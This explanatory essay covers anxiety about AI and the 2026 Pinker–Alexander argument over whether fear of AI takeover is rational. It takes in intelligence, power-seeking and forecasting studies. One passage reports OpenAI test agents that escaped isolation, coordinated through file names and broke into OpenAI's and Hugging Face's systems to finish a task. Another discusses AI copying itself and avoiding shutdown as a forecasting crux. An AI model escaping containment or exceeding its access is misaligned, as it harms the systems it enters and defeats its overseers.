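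Fear of extinction was less prominent in most of the other accounts. Two therapists in Minnesota told CBS that more of their clients were anxious about AI, and one attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty about jobs. The clients of Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, included software engineers who felt they had lost the most interesting part of their work now that AI wrote the code, and parents who feared their children would stop thinking for themselves. Some of Sun's other clients were very enthusiastic about AI. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's annual AI Index, told The Washington Post that most distress about AI concerned more immediate things than a takeover by superintelligence. The psychologist Vaile Wright told the Post that losing a job to AI can hurt so much because people lose a sense of purpose and part of their identity along with their income.

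These reports are easy to misread because "existential" can refer to the end of humanity or to doubts about the meaning of one's own life. The San Francisco psychiatrist Tracy Foose described feeling a form of existential terror when she discovered that a company could copy her face and voice so well that she might believe the video herself. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, a psychologist in Ireland reports that people keep asking where they fit now and what they can offer that AI can't. People were asking these questions in early 2026, months before Coxon resigned, and the questions don't depend on AI killing anyone.

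The nearest thing to a statistic in the Times article has a similar problem. The therapist Rachel Wood asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether clients were raising existential concerns about AI, and about half said yes. A psychologist could say yes because of a single client, so the answers don't show that half of all clients had such concerns. If each psychologist had 30 clients and about 2.3 percent of clients raised these concerns, about half of the psychologists would have heard them at least once. Psychologists who attend a workshop about AI may also be more likely to notice the subject or ask about it.

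Therapists can't estimate how common this distress is among the public, because they see only people who seek help and can pay for it. Several of the therapists reporters interviewed work near technology companies, where clients are most likely to bring up AI. Reporters writing about AI anxiety also have little reason to quote therapists who haven't encountered it.

Even a real increase in clients who mention AI might not mean that more people are anxious. Someone with generalized anxiety disorder may have worried about the climate last year and about AI this year because the news changed. A therapist could therefore hear much more about AI without treating more anxious people. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the new mood to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting would be futile.

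Such clients may still suffer badly. A mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder told the Times that she had thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She had read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Part of her believed that she would be safe as long as she kept thinking about it, much as some people who work on AI risk feel safe only while checking the news. Her therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things were outside her control. She also uses an app to contact her elected representatives and ask for stronger rules on AI.

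## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on whether the fear is rational, 2026

On September 20, 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker had been skeptical of AI doomsday scenarios since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and his recent social media posts on the subject had frustrated Alexander. Pinker declined, but the two argued in long open letters and essays for the next two months.

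Pinker and Alexander are unlikely opponents, since Pinker calls them both rationalists and says they agree on almost everything. Alexander had once defended Pinker against readers who said they had lost all respect for him over AI. In *Steven Pinker*, Stafforini quotes Alexander's advice to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and just judge the ideas, though Alexander was finding that advice harder to follow by 2026.

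### The challenge and the replies

Alexander proposed a debate with an audience vote and money at stake. Shapira gave the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, compared the proposal to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He thought formal debates reward put-downs and reduce complicated questions to two sides. He had taken part in only one, and his opponent, Malcolm Gladwell, opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker approved of betting, but only on predictions that somebody can check. That rule is sensible, though a person who bet on human extinction could never collect. The two could still have bet on something nearer, such as what AI will be able to do in 2028.

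Pinker apologized for any offense but still called most doom scenarios preposterous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, but thinks careful engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control will do more to address them than predictions of doom.

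Alexander replied that he agreed debates are bad for finding the truth, but had not proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, and wanted to read it aloud to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on November 23, borrowed "Really? Really?" as the title of his opening section. He began with a scenario that Alexander helped write, *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker wrote that 2027 was only six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had called it the most likely year. But 2027 was the most likely year for AI to overtake people, and the passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030.

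### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker's main argument is about what "superintelligence" could mean. He thinks people who fear AI picture intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. He thinks a mind is a set of mechanisms that solve particular kinds of problems. In a 2023 interview that a LessWrong member quotes in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* (2023), he called general intelligence as incoherent as a "general machine". He also argues that any intelligent system must learn about the world through observation and experiment, so it can't work out how to make people immortal or take over the universe by deduction alone.

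In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker*, Pinker accepted that a silicon machine could in principle do whatever a human brain does, though he doubted that this was a sensible goal for engineers. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, connects Pinker's view with diminishing returns. Even if intelligence kept increasing, each further increase might bring less power than the one before.

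Alexander answered that he needs only the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". In that sense, he said, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He thinks progress will eventually level off but sees no reason to expect that just below the human level.

He also argued that intelligence does behave somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering.

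This is good evidence that better models tend to be better at nearly everything, but it doesn't rule out a serious weakness. The 80 percent figure describes differences between models, so a weakness that all models shared equally would not affect it. Alexander replies that AI will remain uneven for a time, but that if it keeps improving, it should eventually beat people even at the things it does relatively badly. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI keeps improving in every area that matters.

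Alexander also cited *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a tall, thin person is neither bigger nor smaller than a short, fat one. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. The joke works against the claim that a quality with several dimensions can't be greater overall, but a greater amount may still not be enough for a particular task, as with a cruise ship that can't climb stairs.

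Pinker and Alexander talk past each other mainly about how much intelligence a dangerous machine would need. Pinker argues against the idea of a machine with unlimited knowledge, while Alexander's argument requires only one that is better than people at planning, persuasion, science and a few other things. Pinker's point about experiments is relevant to both kinds of machine, and is the usual objection to the first step of the community's argument.

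### Pinker's predictions and the AI of late 2026

Alexander also accused Pinker of repeatedly mistaking the current limits of AI for permanent ones, beginning in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 they both took part in an argument about models that couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. By Alexander's account, he expected later models to overcome such failures and Pinker did not. GPT-4 could answer the question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

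Those doubts look weak now. By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question. His *AI #196* recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

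Pinker had already admitted in 2022, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, that large networks had proved his intuitions wrong. But he denied that these surprises put AI on a path to "omniscience and omnipotence", and nothing since has shown that they do.

Pinker was also partly right in 2023 when he predicted that people would probably always have devices that beat them at some challenges and not at others. Alexander agrees that this describes AI now, and Mowshowitz still calls AI remarkably bad at writing in his November roundup. But "always" is doubtful, because the list of things that people do better than AI has become much shorter since 2023.

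The proofs don't answer his argument about experiments, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory. Forecasting is a somewhat better test, since it requires knowledge of the world. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But they can do this by reading what others have observed, so it's still unclear how quickly an AI could learn something nobody has written down.

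Even a perfect record of predicting AI's abilities wouldn't show that AI will kill people. AI's progress in mathematics makes the first step of the community's argument more plausible, because it shows that machines can outperform people at difficult thinking. But it provides little evidence about what the machines will pursue, whether people will give them power, or whether anyone could correct a mistake.

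Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anybody will build a superintelligence, and a 2 percent chance that it would kill everyone if built. They would put the total risk at 1 percent. If the recent proofs convince them that somebody will certainly build one, their estimate rises only to 2 percent. To reach Alexander's 20 percent, they would also have to change their mind about how the machine would behave.

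### Whether a clever machine would seek power

Pinker thinks that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved in competition with one another, he argues, but engineers can build intelligence without the desire to dominate. He also objects to the "paperclip maximizer" scenario, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other "artificially stupid", and says that a technologically sophisticated society would not invent such a system and put it in charge.

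Members of the community agree with much of the first point. The second step of their own argument is that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, so it wouldn't automatically want to dominate. Pinker argues against the idea that a machine would seek power for its own sake. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, community members complain that he overlooks the third step, that a machine may seek power because it is useful for other goals.

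He could reply that this depends on how a machine pursues its goals. A chess program doesn't try to win by obtaining a bigger computer or bribing the referee, because its designers have limited it to moves on the board. The community's argument applies only to a system that considers all sorts of actions in the world and isn't held back by other goals.

One incident in July 2026 suggests that companies may build such systems by accident. OpenAI was testing a group of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that the agents got out, coordinated through the names they gave to files, and broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. They were trying to complete a task, and they did this even though it was illegal. OpenAI learned of the incident from Hugging Face.

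This doesn't show that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, and cheating on a test is very different from killing people. But it weakens Pinker's claim that a sophisticated society wouldn't empower a single-minded machine. That claim depends on the people who build AI having good sense, and Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how reckless they would be. He would now have a stronger argument if he called for better engineering instead of predicting that engineers will be careful.

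A third disagreement concerns the machines' dependence on people. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards the two men points in Rand's voice, gives both sides. Pinker regards AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand control over to the machines. The ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes accounts for this dependence, since its AI covers the land with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Both men could therefore be right for a while, with the insurance lasting until people automate the factories and power stations.

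Pinker and Alexander only roughly share the view Robbins attributes to both, that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker wants oversight and liability, while Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down. By Robbins's own account, Alexander also thinks that if alignment research fails, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans. Alexander takes seriously the possibility that machines might suffer, but Pinker calls concern about it "depraved".

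### Explaining the other side's feelings

Alexander was angrier about explanations of why he holds his beliefs than about these arguments. He accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker replied that he had never criticized Alexander or called him names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

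The distinction is fair, but Pinker has not always limited himself to criticizing ideas. In a chapter for the book *Possible Minds*, he traced prophecies of AI doom to psychological biases. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit he meant was stringing together dubious assumptions, which is a criticism of their reasoning, but the remark about membership is not.

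Other critics explain the fear differently. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan tells Mounk that the fear exists mainly because films and books have spread it for years. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* attributes it to status. It argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are too advanced for anyone else to understand, and that these men think AI is so dangerous because they now believe the myth themselves.

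The most developed explanation is a taste for apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilization, and concludes that the demand for such predictions far exceeds the supply of actual disasters. It finds nothing similar at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so it looks for a cause in modern Western culture. Another such prediction, from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, was that the world's population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna that marked the day.

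A list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, because if one of the predictions had come true and killed everybody, nobody would be left to list it. The list is better evidence against milder predictions, such as mass starvation from overpopulation, which would have left survivors to record it but didn't happen as forecast. Palladium itself says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern.

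Community members often suspect that skeptics are calm because they find the danger too uncomfortable to consider, and Yudkowsky had warned of self-deception in 2022. This explanation is no better than the critics' explanations of the fear. A person may be calm because the thought of extinction is unbearable or because they have studied the argument and found a flaw in it, and an observer would have trouble telling which.

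Suppose two tenants disagree about whether the boiler in their basement is leaking carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. One has been anxious about gas since childhood. The other would have to pay for a hotel if the landlord turned off the boiler. Each can explain the other's opinion, and both explanations may be correct, but neither affects whether the boiler is leaking, and the tenants need a detector to find out.

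If they can't get one, a neighbor may have to decide whom to trust, and then their characters do matter. Suppose 2 percent of such boilers leak. The anxious tenant would complain of a headache in 90 percent of buildings with a leak, but also in 60 percent of those without one, so the complaint raises the probability of a leak only to 3 percent. The same complaint from a calmer tenant, who would make it in 90 percent of buildings with a leak and 5 percent of those without, raises the probability to 27 percent. If the anxious tenant shows the neighbor a detector with a high reading, the anxiety no longer matters.

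With AI, most people are in the neighbor's position. They can't assess the technical arguments, so it is reasonable for them to ask who gains from a claim. Cal Newport had contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Singal, who says he donates to effective altruist causes and may be biased, points out that Huang's company sells the chips and has more to lose from public alarm than almost any other. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, finds that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the campaign against people who warn about AI, but acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

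Money is a less obvious motive for Pinker, a professor who had expressed the same doubts for eight years. His record is more relevant, and anyone who relies on his judgment about how far AI will advance should take his earlier mistakes into account. Judging people by their records can also favor the other side. Aaronson, writing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and that the least he could do was update his views. But AI becoming powerful is only part of what they forecast, and Yudkowsky's earlier dates for disaster were wrong.

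A person can also think the fear is justified and still distrust the people who hold it. In an interview with Shapira, Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI, put the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percents. Yet he called the people who want to pause AI "bad people" and claimed that they know deep down they are making things worse.

### Two groups of forecasters look for the source of their disagreement

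Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points" in his essay, according to Robbins. His older complaint about chains of assumptions explains why he might distrust such estimates. If an argument has several steps, small differences at each step produce a large difference at the end. Someone who gives each of the community's four steps a probability of about 67 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of 20 percent. Someone who gives each about 32 percent gets 1 percent. The first total is 20 times the second, though neither person sounds unreasonable about any single step.

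The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had tried to find out where such differences come from. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to understand why. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics discussed one another's arguments and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants were all specialists in AI or existential risk, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

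| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all because the worried group lowered its estimate. Each group changed its estimate by about a fifth. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The disagreement was almost intact after eight weeks of discussion, so it is hard to explain it by saying that either side hadn't heard the other's case.

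The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about one point of the remaining 20-point gap.

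The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Pinker's point about slow experiments would appeal to the skeptics, and Alexander's extrapolation from animals to machines to the worried group.

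The project had only 22 participants, chosen by the institute because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how opinion divides more widely. It also took place before most of the progress that Alexander cites. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of only 2.3 percent of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that score in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less about the speed of AI, and especially to doubt the skeptics' assumption that change will be slow.

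By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on some tests as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). In response, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward by five months. The July break-in also moved the world closer to the METR crux, but breaking into a company's computers during a test is easier than surviving for months without human help.

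Alexander hopes that AI forecasters can now take on harder questions, including conditional ones such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A crux is a conditional question about how much the risk of catastrophe would change if some earlier event happened. AI forecasters have earned their reputation on questions with answers that people could later check, and Alexander thinks researchers still need to learn how far that success extends to other kinds of questions. Forecasts of human extinction are an especially hard case, because nobody could ever score one as correct.
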